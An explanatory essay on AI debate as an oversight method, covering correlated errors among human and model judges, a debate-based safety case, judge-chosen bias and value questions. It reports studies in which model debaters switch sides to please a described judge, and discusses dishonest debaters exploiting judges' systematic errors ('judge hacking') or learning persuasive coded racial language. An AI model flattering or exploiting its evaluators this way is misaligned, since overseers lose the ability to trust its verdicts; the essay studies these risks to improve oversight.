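The French mathematician Condorcet explained in 1785 how a group can be more reliable than its members. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) describes the modern version of his theorem, in which each judge votes independently and is right more often than chance. The majority then becomes more likely to be right as the group grows. If each judge is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 71% of the time with seven judges and 98% of the time with 101.

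Under the theorem, adding judges who are usually wrong makes the majority less accurate. If each judge is right 40% of the time, the majority is right 29% of the time on a panel of seven and 2% of the time on a panel of 101. In the experiment on little-known technologies, people who began with a false general belief were right 44% of the time after a debate. The majority on a panel of seven such people, voting independently, would be right about 38% of the time.

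Judges are independent when one judge's mistake on a question makes the others no more likely to be mistaken. A shared political lean breaks this independence because it leads the judges to make mistakes on the same questions.

Suppose seven judges all dislike minimum wages and hear many debates about their effects. Each judge is right 80% of the time in the half of the debates where the true answer suits their politics, and 40% of the time in the other half. Each is therefore right 60% of the time overall, so a test of average accuracy wouldn't distinguish them from the independent judges above.

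| Panel | One judge | Majority of 7 | Majority of 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 60% | 71% | 98% |
| Everyone leans the same way | 60% | 63% | 51% |
| Two opposite leans, almost evenly split | 60% | 73% | 99% |

The larger uniform panel does worse than a single judge. It is almost always right when the true answer matches the judges' shared lean and almost always wrong otherwise. In the mixed panel, about half the judges lean towards the true answer on every question, so the two groups' mistakes offset each other. This assumes that the leans are equally strong and that the judges don't influence one another.

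Adding like-minded judges also makes the training reward worse. When the truth is unwelcome, the truth advantage is −20 percentage points with one of these judges, −42 with seven and −96 with 101. Designers could avoid this amplification by rewarding debaters in proportion to their share of the votes, as Kenton and colleagues did with eight votes from one model. The truthful side would then receive 40% of the reward on average, however many judges voted, but the false side would still receive more.

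Unanimity can mislead too. Seven independent judges who are each right 60% of the time are right about 94% of the time when they all agree. But when the seven like-minded judges all agree on a question where the truth is unwelcome, they are wrong about 94% of the time.

### How many opinions do nine models have?

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested whether models from different companies judge independently, using nine models from seven families, including OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's. The main task was to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The answer key was the majority view of 100 people.

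Kohli measured how far the models' mistakes coincided and converted the result into an equivalent number of independent votes:

*n*<sub>eff</sub> = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

Here *k* is the number of judges and *φ* is the average correlation between their errors, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones. The panel had nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, which gave it about 2.2 effective votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that above about 2.6.

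The panel of nine judges was right on 72.0% of the main task's items, and the best single model was right on 71.8%. If the judges' errors had been independent, the panel would have been right on about 94%. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Item difficulty explained only 6.8% of the shortfall.

More sophisticated ways of counting the votes barely helped. Across four datasets, established methods closed at most 11% of the gap, even when they could use the correct answers. In a separate test of smaller models, *SLMJury* (2026) found that the best three-judge panel was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge.

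None of these tasks involved debates or politics, so the figure of two effective votes may not carry over to political debates. Kohli's answer key came from a human majority, so the test would also have missed any mistake that most people share, and such mistakes could matter most on political questions.

### Panels that read debates

Carro and colleagues tested panels on debates directly. For the voting results, they regrouped people who had already judged a debate, instead of recruiting new panels.

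| How the human panel decided | Right before the debate | Right after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Both gains were statistically significant, but they probably came mostly from the debates. After reading a debate, individual judges in roughly the same pool were right about 61% of the time, so a simple vote added only a point or two. A majority of three independent judges with that accuracy would be right 66% of the time. The panels also started below chance, as the individual judges had, which makes the improvement look larger.

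Weighting votes by confidence helped because confident judges were more often right. Judges who rated their confidence at 85 or more after the debate were correct 75% of the time. On political questions, confidence may reflect loyalty instead of knowledge. In the COVID-19 debates, two-thirds of the judges who began confident and wrong stayed wrong, and weighted voting would give such judges extra influence.

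Carro and colleagues also had groups of two to four people discuss the debate for up to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator. Accuracy barely changed, going from 63.0% before the discussion to 62.2% after it.

Larger panels of model judges were not reliably more accurate. Majority votes were right 53.8% of the time with three judges and 56.3% with seven, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This is weaker evidence about panel size than it seems. The researchers gave some judges a true belief and the rest a false one, and the majority was always larger by one judge. The majority held the false belief in half the panels, so if judges simply voted according to their beliefs, panels of either size would be right 50% of the time.

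The more revealing result came when the models discussed their verdicts. Some panels were all copies of Claude Sonnet 4, while others used five different models.

| Panel | Correct minority judges who gave way | Incorrect minority judges who gave way |
|---|---|---|
| 3 judges, one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| 7 judges, one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| 3 judges, mixed models | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| 7 judges, mixed models | 11.1% | 27.8% |

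In the single-model panels, outnumbered judges abandoned a correct answer more often than an incorrect one. In mixed panels, the pattern reversed, though the reversal is statistically clear only with seven judges. Discussion raised the accuracy of judges in the seven-member mixed panels from 58.3% to 64.3%. Requiring agreement lowered accuracy the most, from 49.0% to 44.0% in three-judge panels, partly because panels that began with a correct majority abandoned the correct answer during discussion.

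Carro and colleagues suggest that this could challenge the claim that lies are harder to defend than to refute. They also offer the simpler explanation that the judges with false beliefs may have followed their instructions more stubbornly. The benefit of mixed panels is also uncertain, because their members differed in both demographic persona and underlying model.

Every panel, including those made up of a single model, contained judges with both beliefs, so there was always a dissenter. If every judge on a panel began with the same false belief, there would be no disagreement in which one judge could give way to another.

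### Evidence that uniform groups can still learn

People who share a political allegiance can correct one another. Becker, Porter and Centola (2019), in *The wisdom of partisan crowds*, studied people who exchanged beliefs about politically charged facts only with members of their own party. The groups became more accurate and the parties' beliefs moved closer together, although theories of polarisation predict that such groups will become more extreme and less accurate.

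This result and the table of leaning panels can both be true, though they seem to conflict. The table assumes that judges vote yes or no without learning anything from each other. When people estimate a quantity, they can correct their individual errors even if their shared error remains.

In an invented example, a minimum-wage rise eliminated 40 jobs. Four opponents of the policy guess 60, 80, 100 and 240, an average of 120. After they compare answers, the person who guessed 240 lowers the guess to 100, and the average falls to 85, which is much closer to the truth. But if the debate is about whether the rise eliminated more than 50 jobs, all four would give the wrong answer both before and after the exchange.

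Incentives matter too. George Washington University's *Echo Chambers May Not Be as Dangerous as You Think* reports Becker's caution that the participants had reasons to be accurate, and that a group hoping to stir up controversy might behave differently. A judge whose employer or movement prefers one verdict also has a motive that competes with accuracy.

Mixed groups may also be better at finding and arguing over evidence. In *The wisdom of polarized crowds*, Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2019) analysed millions of Wikipedia edits and found that politically diverse teams of editors wrote better articles than uniform or moderate teams. However, editors choose which articles to work on, and revising an article many times differs from voting on a short debate.

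Diversity also does less good if people ignore the other side. *Epistemic spillovers* (Marks, Copland and colleagues, 2019) found that people thought others who shared their politics were better at unrelated tasks, and turned to them for help even when others were more accurate. A mixed panel might therefore do better voting separately than discussing the case, at least if its members know one another's politics.

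### The weak point in the safety argument

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, by Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, sets out a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting, for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. Part of the argument is that the idealised verdict, which debate is supposed to recover with little effort, is usually true.

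For debate to favour the truth, judges must not make large systematic errors, such as those caused by claims that play on people's emotions. In one proposal, a model imitates human judges, because people couldn't judge every debate in training. The developer therefore has to show that the people's answers are close enough to reality and that the model's answers are close enough to the people's.

Evidence that judges' systematic error is small enough would come partly from trial debates. In mathematics, researchers can compare judges' answers with known ones, but success there may not carry over to other subjects. In those subjects, researchers can check for known biases, but this leaves unknown ones undetected. They also don't know how much systematic error would be tolerable. Buhl and colleagues expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the safety case, and say that the case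 as a whole is not strong with current techniques.

They limit the case to conceptual and empirical questions about AI research and exclude questions that involve value judgements. They consider moral and emotional bias less common in this field, but they still expect ordinary reasoning errors. A developer who wanted to use debate on immigration or minimum wages would need a new argument about the judges, which would probably be harder to make.

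#### Letting a debater overrule some answers

One idea in the safety case is to let debaters block questions on which people are likely to be biased. Researchers at the AI Security Institute have worked out a version that doesn't require knowing in advance which questions people will get wrong. They assume only that people answer at most a small fraction, *ε*, of questions wrongly.

Alice tries to prove a claim and Bob tries to defeat it. Bob commits to a rule that marks up to a fraction *ε* of all questions as unreliable. Whenever the debate reaches a marked question, he can replace the human answer with any answer he likes. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only if she has an argument that holds under every possible set of errors of that size. In practice, a saved copy of Bob would identify the questions to reject, and the designers would test it on a sample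 of questions to check that it didn't reject too many.

In the earlier example of 60 minimum-wage studies, readers wrongly rejected 16 that had found no job losses, which left 24 showing a loss and 20 showing none. If each study counts as one question, the readers were wrong on 27% of them.

With *ε* set at 27%, Bob can restore the 16 rejected studies and defeat the false claim that jobs were lost. But if Alice makes the true claim, that no jobs were lost, the readers' own answers already defeat her by 24 to 20. The rule therefore stops the readers' lean from establishing the false claim, but it also leaves the true claim unestablished.

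The result also depends on which questions the fraction covers. Questions about minimum wages are a tiny share of all the questions people might answer, so Bob could mark every one of them, even with *ε* at 1%, and nobody could ever prove anything about minimum wages. Conversely, skilled debaters might steer towards the questions people get wrong, so that people err on 1% of ordinary questions but on far more of those that a debate reaches.

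Choosing *ε* is difficult too. One suggestion is to compare people's usual answers with those of larger teams that have more time and expertise. Another is to raise *ε* until the system stops being useful and then lower it slightly. The first method would miss a lean that the larger teams share, and the second sets *ε* by how high it can go while the system stays useful, regardless of the true error rate.

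#### Errors that debaters go looking for

Carro and colleagues discuss *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*, a 2026 paper in which Voudouris, Witte and Akata argue that systematic judge errors could let dishonest debaters win and that diverse juries might reduce the risk. Voudouris and colleagues predict that majority voting will preserve an error the judges share, however large the jury. They also stress that a jury has to withstand the claims a dishonest debater could find in the worst case, which may be much harder to judge than the average claim.

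The worst case matters because Alice can choose which argument to make. Suppose a judge is wrong on 5% of small questions, and Alice has ten possible arguments for a false conclusion, each of which depends on a different small question. The chance that the judge would get at least one of those questions wrong is about 40%, and a skilled Alice will look for the argument that depends on it.

If three judges make independent errors, their majority is wrong on 0.7% of questions, and the chance that at least one of the ten arguments works falls to about 7%. That chance stays at 40% if the judges all make the same errors. The experiments by Carro and colleagues don't test this, because their debaters argued for assigned statements and couldn't search for the judges' weak spots.

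An opponent might protect the judges by pointing out the error, but only if the opponent notices it. If the debaters and the judge are versions of the same model, all three may miss the same errors. Zhou (2026) argues in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* that training a model against its own judgements fails for a related reason: the model's verdict on an answer it is shown doesn't reliably indicate whether the answer is correct.

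### Who chooses the judges?

The results so far concern judges whose shared lean was unintended. But whoever runs the training also chooses the judges, or the people whose judgements a model will imitate, so a government, company or political movement could choose only its own supporters. None of the experiments described here trained debaters with such a panel as judge, so we can only infer its effects.

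The figures for the judges who dislike minimum wages show which way the result would probably go if all the judges leaned the same way. Two simple strategies for a debater are always defending the truth and always defending the answer the movement prefers.

| Strategy | Wins with one adherent | Wins with a majority of 7 | Wins with a majority of 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defend the truth | 60% | 63% | 51% |
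| Always defend the movement's answer | 70% | 84% | 99% |

Training would favour the second strategy, and more strongly with a larger panel. The strategy is also easy to learn, because a debater only needs to know what the movement believes. Kenton and colleagues observe that convincing a model judge is often easier than solving the task, and a judge inclined towards a particular answer should be even easier to convince of it.

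The people running the training might not notice that their judges all lean the same way, because the judges would agree with each other, give confident verdicts and find the trained system's arguments sound. They could also choose such a panel without meaning to. People in the study by Marks and colleagues thought that those who shared their politics were more competent. Organisers who think the same could fill a panel with allies while sincerely trying to pick the best judges. A company that recruits judges from its own staff could get the same result without asking about politics.

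#### What the protocol can do

Debate offers some protection when it narrows the dispute to something like a payroll record, which even an adherent will probably read correctly. It doesn't when the last step is a value judgement. Bob's power to overrule some answers can block conclusions that depend on the adherents' bias, if *ε* is large enough. Rewarding debaters for changing the judges' beliefs, instead of for winning the verdict, can also help if the judges respond to good evidence at all.

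A stricter rule would reward a debater only for winning over two panels with opposite leans. With seven judges on each panel and the accuracy figures used above, the true answer would win both panels in about 28% of debates and the false answer in about 2%. About 70% of debates would have no winner, but 92% of the winning answers would be true. Like the earlier tables, these figures are only arithmetic on invented judges, and no experiment described here tested the rule. The rule would also favour answers that neither side minds over true ones that one side strongly resists.

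Someone still has to choose the judges for both panels and decide which political division the panels should represent. Two panels that disagree about the minimum wage may share a mistaken view of another country. The protocol does not cover how judges are chosen, so it does not prevent an organiser from filling both panels with allies.

#### What has to come from outside

The strongest outside protection would be for someone other than the developer to choose the judges, or at least for the developer to publish how it chose them and what instructions it gave them. Outsiders could then give a sample of the same debates to other judges. If the verdicts varied with the judges' politics, the training reward probably depended on the original judges' politics too.

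Too little disagreement in the judges' voting records can be a sign of shared errors, and an auditor can check for it without knowing the right answers. Good judges who err independently should often disagree. Sasahara and colleagues calculate that with 20 advisers who are each right 90% of the time, at least two will dissent in about 61% of cases, although the majority is almost certain to be right. The seven like-minded judges in the example would be unanimous in 12% of debates, compared with 3% for independent judges of the same overall accuracy. But judges also tend to agree on easy questions, so an auditor would have to allow for difficulty before concluding that they share a lean.

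A more direct test would mix in debates about settled facts, some welcome to the people running the training and some embarrassing to them. The auditor would report the judges' accuracy on each kind separately. The judges in the example would be right on 80% of the questions with welcome answers and 40% of those with embarrassing answers, and fifty questions of each kind would easily reveal that gap. The auditor would need settled questions similar enough to the contested ones that the judges lean the same way on both, and enough independence to choose questions with embarrassing answers.

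## What can debate show where no answer is agreed to be correct?

An auditor can detect a judge's political lean with questions whose answers are known, but value questions have no agreed answers. Li and colleagues point out that many tasks people want AI systems to do are subjective or loosely described, so people still have to check the results. Designers who use debate for such tasks need to decide what it should achieve when nobody can mark its verdicts right or wrong.

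### One policy question, taken apart

Suppose a country is considering whether to lower its voting age from 18 to 16, as a neighbouring country did ten years ago. Alice argues for the change and Bob against it. Their arguments mix four kinds of claim.

| Kind of claim | Example | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | In the neighbour's last election, 60% of 16- and 17-year-olds voted | Electoral records |
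| Prediction | People who can vote at 16 will vote more often as adults | Later elections, if the country makes the change |
| Definition | Sixteen-year-olds are mature enough to vote | An agreed meaning of "mature", then evidence |
| Weighting of values | Giving more people a say matters more than how well informed the average voter is | Nothing that both sides accept |

Bob can catch a false statement of fact. If the records show that only 45% of the neighbour's 16- and 17-year-olds voted, he can quote the records.

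He can also catch Alice if she misreports the evidence for her prediction, but he can't show that the prediction is false before the elections take place. If the country keeps its voting age at 18, the prediction will never be tested. Without a result, two honest debaters can disagree about whether the neighbour is similar enough to be a guide.

Disputes about definitions can look like disputes about facts. Suppose Alice and Bob are debating whether 16-year-olds are mature enough to vote. Alice cites tests in which 16-year-olds reason as well as adults when they have time to think, and Bob cites tests in which they do worse under pressure from friends. Both may be reporting the tests accurately. Cross-examination can make them say which ability they mean by "mature", and evidence can then show whether 16-year-olds have it. But which ability a voter should have is partly a question of value.

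Now suppose that Alice and Bob agree on everything except how to weigh the values. On a scale they both accept, the change would do 4 points of good by including more people and 3 points of harm by making the average voter less informed. Alice gives the two equal weight and gets +1. Bob counts each point of harm one and a half times and gets 4 − 4.5, or −0.5. In the restaurant dispute, a false total meant that at least one of the figures behind it was false. Here the same figures lead to one positive total and one negative, and the debaters could argue forever without either of them lying or making a mistake for the other to find.

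The debate is still useful because it has shown that the change is worth making for anyone who gives a point of harm less than one and a third times the weight of a point of good. It might also settle the policy dispute even if Alice and Bob still disagree about values. If better evidence lowered the estimated harm to 2 points, Alice's total would be +2 and Bob's +1, and both would support the change.

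In Clearer Thinking's *How can AIs know what we want if we don't even know?* (2024), a podcast interview with Irving, the host Spencer Greenberg observed that many arguments combine facts, values and inferences, and that people find it hard to tell which is which. For example, Alice might say that 16-year-olds should vote because they pay taxes. It is a fact that they pay taxes, but this supports her case only if taxpayers ought to have a vote. Bob can reply that a six-year-old pays tax on sweets. Alice then has to narrow her principle or accept that six-year-olds should vote, so debate can expose a badly stated value as well as a false factual claim. But Bob may still reject the narrower principle.

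*Are Dilemmas and Conflicts in LLM Alignment Solvable?* (2026) makes a similar distinction. Technical checks may help with conflicts that come from inaccuracy or deception, but many of the deepest conflicts come from unresolved questions in ethics. Its example is the trolley problem, about whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of several. The paper describes this as a tension between two ways of thinking about ethics, with no hidden solution to discover. Some philosophers would disagree and say that one choice is right.

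### What would the truth be?

The meaning of "truth advantage" for a weighting of values depends on which view of such questions is correct.

If some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, one answer about the voting age may be right, and the truth advantage keeps its original meaning. Debate could then favour the truth only if the judge had some ability to recognise a good moral argument. It would fail whenever the judge chose the wrong answer, even if the judge was calm and well informed and everyone else agreed. A panel of eighteenth-century slave owners might have upheld slavery after any number of debates, and on this view they would still have been wrong.

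Nobody can measure the truth advantage in this sense without knowing the moral truths. Irving and Askell set this kind of goodness aside because it is "not yet available as a target for AI training". Testing debate on moral questions that almost everyone now considers settled, such as slavery, would show little about whether the debate helped, because today's judges already know the accepted answers.

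**One view is that the right answer is what the judge would endorse on reflection.** This applies the idealised verdict to values, so debate has to lead the judge to their own considered opinion. In the podcast, Irving said that reflection needn't remove emotion or intuition, since a person may think for a while and decide that their first intuition was right. He would also go only a little way towards reflective equilibrium, the point at which further thought would change nothing, because long chains of reasoning are hard to check and may lead to strange errors.

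Debate is supposed to help the judge reach the considered answer faster than they could alone. In Irving's example, someone asks a model for the best paper on a psychology topic. To check the answer, they would have to read all the other papers. If a rival model has an incentive to find a better paper and can't, that is some evidence the first model was right. In the voting-age debate, the rival would look for a consideration that would change the judge's mind.

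Researchers could test whether a short debate leads judges to the answers they would reach after longer consideration. They could record each judge's verdict after the debate, then give the judges a week with all the evidence and the best arguments from both sides. A verdict would count as correct if it matched that judge's own answer at the end of the week. If 80 of 100 verdicts matched, the truth advantage would be 60 percentage points (80% correct minus 20% incorrect), even if the judges still disagreed with each other, with 70 ending the week in favour of lowering the voting age and 30 against.

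On this view, debate fails when it leads a judge to a verdict they would later take back. For example, a judge might vote for the change after hearing a moving story about one thoughtful 16-year-old, then regret it after learning how unusual that teenager is.

The answer a judge reaches after reflection may depend on which arguments the judge hears first, or on which AI system helps with the reflection. There would then be no single answer for debate to reach. Irving and Askell admit that reflective equilibrium may not be well defined for real people. They cite Sugden, who denies that a human being is a perfectly rational agent inside "an error-prone psychological shell".

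The conversation may also change the judge's values instead of revealing them. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) warns that people whose moral views shift after talking to a model may only be complying outwardly, so it examines whether the shifts last for weeks. A lasting shift is better evidence of a considered opinion than a brief shift, but the effects of successful manipulation can last too.

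Some people think that when someone who knows the facts says inclusion matters more than informed voting, they are only expressing a commitment, and that no commitment of this kind is more correct than another. On this view, the truth advantage is undefined for the weighting itself, and judges who divide evenly between Alice and Bob haven't made a mistake. Debate can only help judges get right the parts of the dispute that have answers, such as whether the turnout figures are accurate and what each policy would do. It would fail if a false figure decided the verdict, and it would mislead people if the system later presented the verdict as a discovery about what is right.

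These views can lead to different assessments of the same debate. Suppose a judge hears only accurate claims, votes to lower the voting age and still agrees with the vote a year later. The debate has succeeded if its aim was to help the judge reach a considered opinion. If there are moral truths, the judge may still be wrong. If there are none, the judge has made an informed choice, but the debate hasn't shown that the other choice would have been a mistake.

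### Why debate was meant to cover values

Debate's designers intended it for more than factual questions. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell start from the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. They think human values are too complex to write down as simple rules, so they propose asking people many questions about which actions or outcomes are better and training a model on the answers.

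Direct questions have several weaknesses. People tend to answer quickly, and their answers reflect biases such as favouring their own group. They may lack specialist knowledge, and some questions, such as how to design the best transit system, are too complex for anyone to work through. The right answer can also depend on local custom. In a game where one player entrusts money to another, one community may expect the second player to return at least half, while another may not.

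Debate was meant to reach the reasoning behind people's judgements. A judge may be able to follow an argument they would never have thought of, and a biased judge who is willing to adjust may do so when a debater points out the bias.

Debate may strengthen a judge's bias. If a judge has an ethical bias and welcomes statements that support it, a debater's best strategy is to make more of them. Irving and Askell mention that a system could learn to express policy arguments in coded racial language because that made the arguments more convincing. They suspect that debate would improve the judgement of people above the threshold of ability described in the 2018 paper, but worsen the errors of people below it. The threshold may differ between questions, and it is hard to find by experiment for value questions because researchers would need to know which verdicts were wrong.

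Irving and Askell suggest a test that doesn't require knowing the full correct answer. Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers about 5,000 résumés, randomly assigning each a name that sounded either White or African American. The names affected how often employers responded to otherwise identical résumés. Nobody knows which applicants the employers should have called, but most people agree that the name shouldn't have mattered. If a few rounds of debate about each résumé reduced the effect of the name, that would be evidence that debate can correct a bias.

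A similar test would work for a debate on lowering the voting age. Researchers could show two groups of judges the same debate, but tell one group that young voters mostly support the left and the other that they mostly support the right. If left-wing judges favoured lowering the age only when told it would help the left, the principles they gave as reasons probably didn't decide their verdicts. The test would not detect a bias that affected both groups equally, such as a low opinion of teenagers.

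Irving and Askell want an AI system to recognise when people would still disagree after reflection, and then to choose an action that is reasonable whichever side is right, or else leave the question to further human deliberation. They hope inaction will usually be a safe fallback, though they admit it may not be the best choice.

In the voting-age debate, leaving the law alone gives Bob what he wants, so inaction isn't neutral. An AI adviser could still explain the disagreement and decline to pick a winner. The country's voters would then decide, and they don't include anyone aged 16 or 17.

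### Debates about moral dilemmas

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, an October 2025 paper by Carro, Mester and others, tested debate on subjective questions. Unlike the COVID-19 claims in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, these questions had no agreed correct answers, so the researchers couldn't measure the judge's accuracy. Instead, they studied whether models argue better for what they believe.

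The study began with 300 questions, of which 250 came from two collections of moral scenarios and 50 were matters of opinion, such as whether artificial general intelligence is a threat to humanity. In one scenario, a scientist realises that the military will probably use their creation for mass destruction, and must decide whether to keep working on it.

The debaters were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. The researchers asked each model every question five times, told it to take a clear side, and counted its most common answer as its belief. They then reworded the questions and dropped any that at least one model answered inconsistently, which left 145. A "belief" here is therefore a consistent answer, which the researchers call a relatively weak measure. A model might give the same answer every time only because its training rewarded that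 answer.

Next, they asked each model which side it wanted to defend before a particular judge, whom they had described in a way that conflicted with the model's belief. For instance, a model that put duty ahead of retribution might face a vindictive judge who approved of vigilantes. Only the debaters received these descriptions. The real judge was a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was told to be objective and given no character to play.

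Each debater wrote three turns of about 200 words, alternating with its opponent in some debates and writing at the same time in others. In the simultaneous debates, every pair of models argued both sides of each question, and the judge read the arguments in both orders. The researchers also ran consultancies.

**Debaters preferred the side that suited the judge.** Without a description of the judge, the four models rarely abandoned their own belief. All of them did so much more often when the description showed that the judge disagreed with it. Claude and Gemini switched more often before a consultancy, but OpenAI's models switched more often before a debate, so having an opponent doesn't reliably discourage a model from telling judges what they want to hear.

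**The second speaker had an advantage.** When debaters took turns, the second speaker won significantly more than half the time in every pairing except o3 against Gemini. The second speaker can answer everything the first has said, and the first cannot reply to the second's final turn.

**Models were more persuasive when they argued for their own belief.** All four had higher Elo ratings when defending a belief than when opposing it, and the pattern also held in the consultancies. General skill mattered too, as o3 won 80% of its debates against Gemini when both wrote at the same time.

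The researchers gave GPT-5-chat pairs of arguments that another model had written for opposite sides of the same question, without saying which side that model believed. GPT-5-chat tended to rate the argument against that model's belief as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence.

The last two results seem to conflict, since the side whose arguments got higher marks did worse in debates. The researchers suggest that lying takes people more effort and leads them to tell more elaborate stories, though they don't know whether this applies to AI systems. Another possibility is that the side the model believes often has an obvious reason in its favour, so a model arguing the other side has to write a more careful case. Either way, training could push debaters in different directions depending on whether the judge rewards the better-written argument or the more convincing answer.

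The judge's own opinions make the advantage of sincere debaters hard to interpret. The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, chose the same side of a question about 85% of the time in debates, regardless of who defended it, and 78% of the time in consultancies. The researchers think its prior beliefs played a substantial part in its decisions.

Many of the questions also weren't very contested. One asked whether a personal trainer should claim qualifications they don't have, and another whether a judge should take a bribe. Dropping every question on which a model wavered probably removed some of the hardest dilemmas. On the easier ones, the debaters and the judge are likely to share a belief. A model that defends its belief may then win only because the judge already agrees with it. Questions on which the two debaters hold opposite beliefs and the judge has none would give a clearer test.

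### Why sincerity isn't truth

The researchers say their results support the claim that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. They use "lie" to mean a statement the speaker believes is false, whether or not it is. But debate is supposed to favour true answers, and a sincere debater can be wrong. A lawyer who calls a client innocent while believing the client is guilty is lying in this sense, even if the client is in fact innocent.

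If debaters win more often when they argue for what they believe, this helps the truth only if their beliefs are usually true. Suppose two copies of one model debate, the side the model believes wins a share *s* of debates, and the model's belief is correct on a share *c* of questions. If *s* is the same whether or not the belief is correct, the truth advantage (the correct side's win rate minus the incorrect side's) is (2*s* − 1)(2*c* − 1). When *s* is 70%, the truth advantage is 32 percentage points if the model is correct on 90% of questions, zero if it is correct on half, and −16 points if it is correct on 30%.

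When the question is how to weigh values, *c* has no meaning until somebody decides which weighting counts as correct. Debate still gives an advantage to the side that matches the model's existing beliefs. If most models learn in training that inclusion matters more than informed voting, Alice will tend to win, and the judge may think she had the better case.

Durmus and Cardie (2018), in *Exploring the Role of Prior Beliefs for Argument Persuasion*, studied online debates and found that prior beliefs linked to readers' political and religious ideology played a bigger part in persuasion than the debaters' use of language. *Exploring the Role of Argument Structure in Online Debate Persuasion* (2020) describes later work in which a debater's skill, estimated from earlier debates, also helped to predict who would convince the audience. Neither a reader's ideology nor a debater's skill depends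 on which side is right. When verdicts follow ideology this closely, the choice of judges can determine the result.

### What could replace an answer key?

#### Consistent verdicts

Researchers could apply Kovařík and Carey's test of swapping the speaking order to the voting-age debate, because the test doesn't require a known correct answer. They could also repeat the debate with a different model playing Alice.

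A verdict that stays the same under these changes may still be unsound. A judge who always votes to keep the current law, whatever the debaters argue, would be consistent. Claude 3.5 Haiku's steady verdicts on the moral dilemmas may have had a similar cause.

The rules of the discussion can also change how firmly a model holds its view. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) used 1,000 dilemmas from "Am I the Asshole", a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask who was at fault, choosing the posts on which commenters disagreed most. The models were not assigned sides. Each gave a verdict with reasons, read the other's, and could then change its verdict, for up to four rounds.

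When GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash answered at the same time, GPT-4.1 changed its first verdict on only 0.6% of the dilemmas and Gemini on 41.2%. When the models answered one after another, GPT-4.1 was much more likely to go along with verdicts it had already seen. A designer who tested only one format could get highly repeatable results that depended on that format.

#### Agreement between opposed judges

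If judges who began on opposite sides reach the same verdict, neither side's starting opinion can fully explain it. This makes agreement more informative than consistency, as long as the judges vote separately. GPT-4.1 and Gemini agreed on 53.6% of the dilemmas in the first round and on 82.6% by the end. Almost all of the increase came from Gemini switching to GPT-4.1's verdict, so their agreement may show little about the dilemmas.

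Opposed judges can also share a prejudice. Supporters and opponents of a lower voting age may all be adults who underestimate teenagers. And if the judges never agree, that doesn't show that the debate went wrong, because they may just weigh the values differently.

Designers could instead accept disagreement and try to reproduce it. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) starts from the idea that moral dilemmas rarely have a single correct answer, and compares the distribution of models' judgements with that of people's. By this standard, if 60% of the public wants to lower the voting age, about 60% of verdicts should favour doing so. But some of that 60% may hold their view because they believe a false claim about turnout. A debate that corrected this claim would move the verdicts away from public opinion and so score worse.

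#### An accurate transcript

A fact-checker could mark each claim Alice and Bob made as true or false. This would catch the false turnout figure. It would also make sense on all three views of value questions, since none of them gives a reason to want a verdict that rests on a false statement.

A fact-checker would miss the selective use of true statements. In the bridge debate that Holland and colleagues imagined, Alice could describe only the neighbour's best-informed young voters and Bob only its worst-informed, and both would pass. A fact-checker also could not assess the final weighting, because every sentence in the transcript could be true whichever side won.

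#### Fairness to each side

*A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) offers a standard that doesn't require anyone to know the right answer. Stray argues that as many people as possible on each side of a controversial topic should say that an AI system's answer fairly includes their view, and that the share who say so should be the same on every side. He calls this maximum equal approval. Researchers can measure it with a survey, as in this invented example about the voting age.

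| Answer | Supporters who say it is fair to their view | Opponents who say so |
|---|---|---|
| Argues for the change | 85% | 15% |
| Sets out both cases in detail | 55% | 55% |
| Says vaguely that opinions differ | 25% | 25% |

The second answer is the most neutral of these. The survey doesn't ask people whether they agree with the answer or would have written it themselves. Stray compares the idea to Wikipedia's "neutral point of view" policy, under which editors try to describe a dispute so that all the main participants accept how their own views are described. Irving also supported that policy in the podcast, because it reduces the need to combine people's conflicting preferences into one answer.

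A neutral answer may still persuade people. Stray rejects training AI systems to have no effect on anyone's opinions, because such systems would have to hide good arguments or even lie to stop people changing their minds.

The two parts of the definition can conflict. Suppose 55% of each side considers one draft fair, while 70% of supporters and 60% of opponents consider a new draft fair. A strict rule of equal approval would reject the new draft because the shares are unequal, even though more people on both sides consider it fair.

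Researchers could apply Stray's standard to the transcript of an AI debate, though not to the verdict, which has to favour one side. They would ask opponents of the change whether Bob had represented them fairly, and supporters whether Alice had. This would reveal a debater who stated only true facts but left out their side's best argument, an omission a fact-checker might miss.

Approval doesn't guarantee accuracy. Stray expects that if people on each side care about accuracy, the answer with the highest equal approval will probably be rigorous. But they may care more about hearing a favourite statistic. Supporters and opponents could both approve of a transcript in which each side's false figure went unchallenged. Rewarding debaters for approval instead of for winning would also give them less reason to expose each other's errors.

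On heated topics, even the best answer may get little approval, because people tend to see balanced reports as biased against them. Stray suggests that an answer about whether the war in Gaza is a genocide might get only 20% approval on each side. It would then be hard to tell whether the answer was unfair or the readers were impossible to please.

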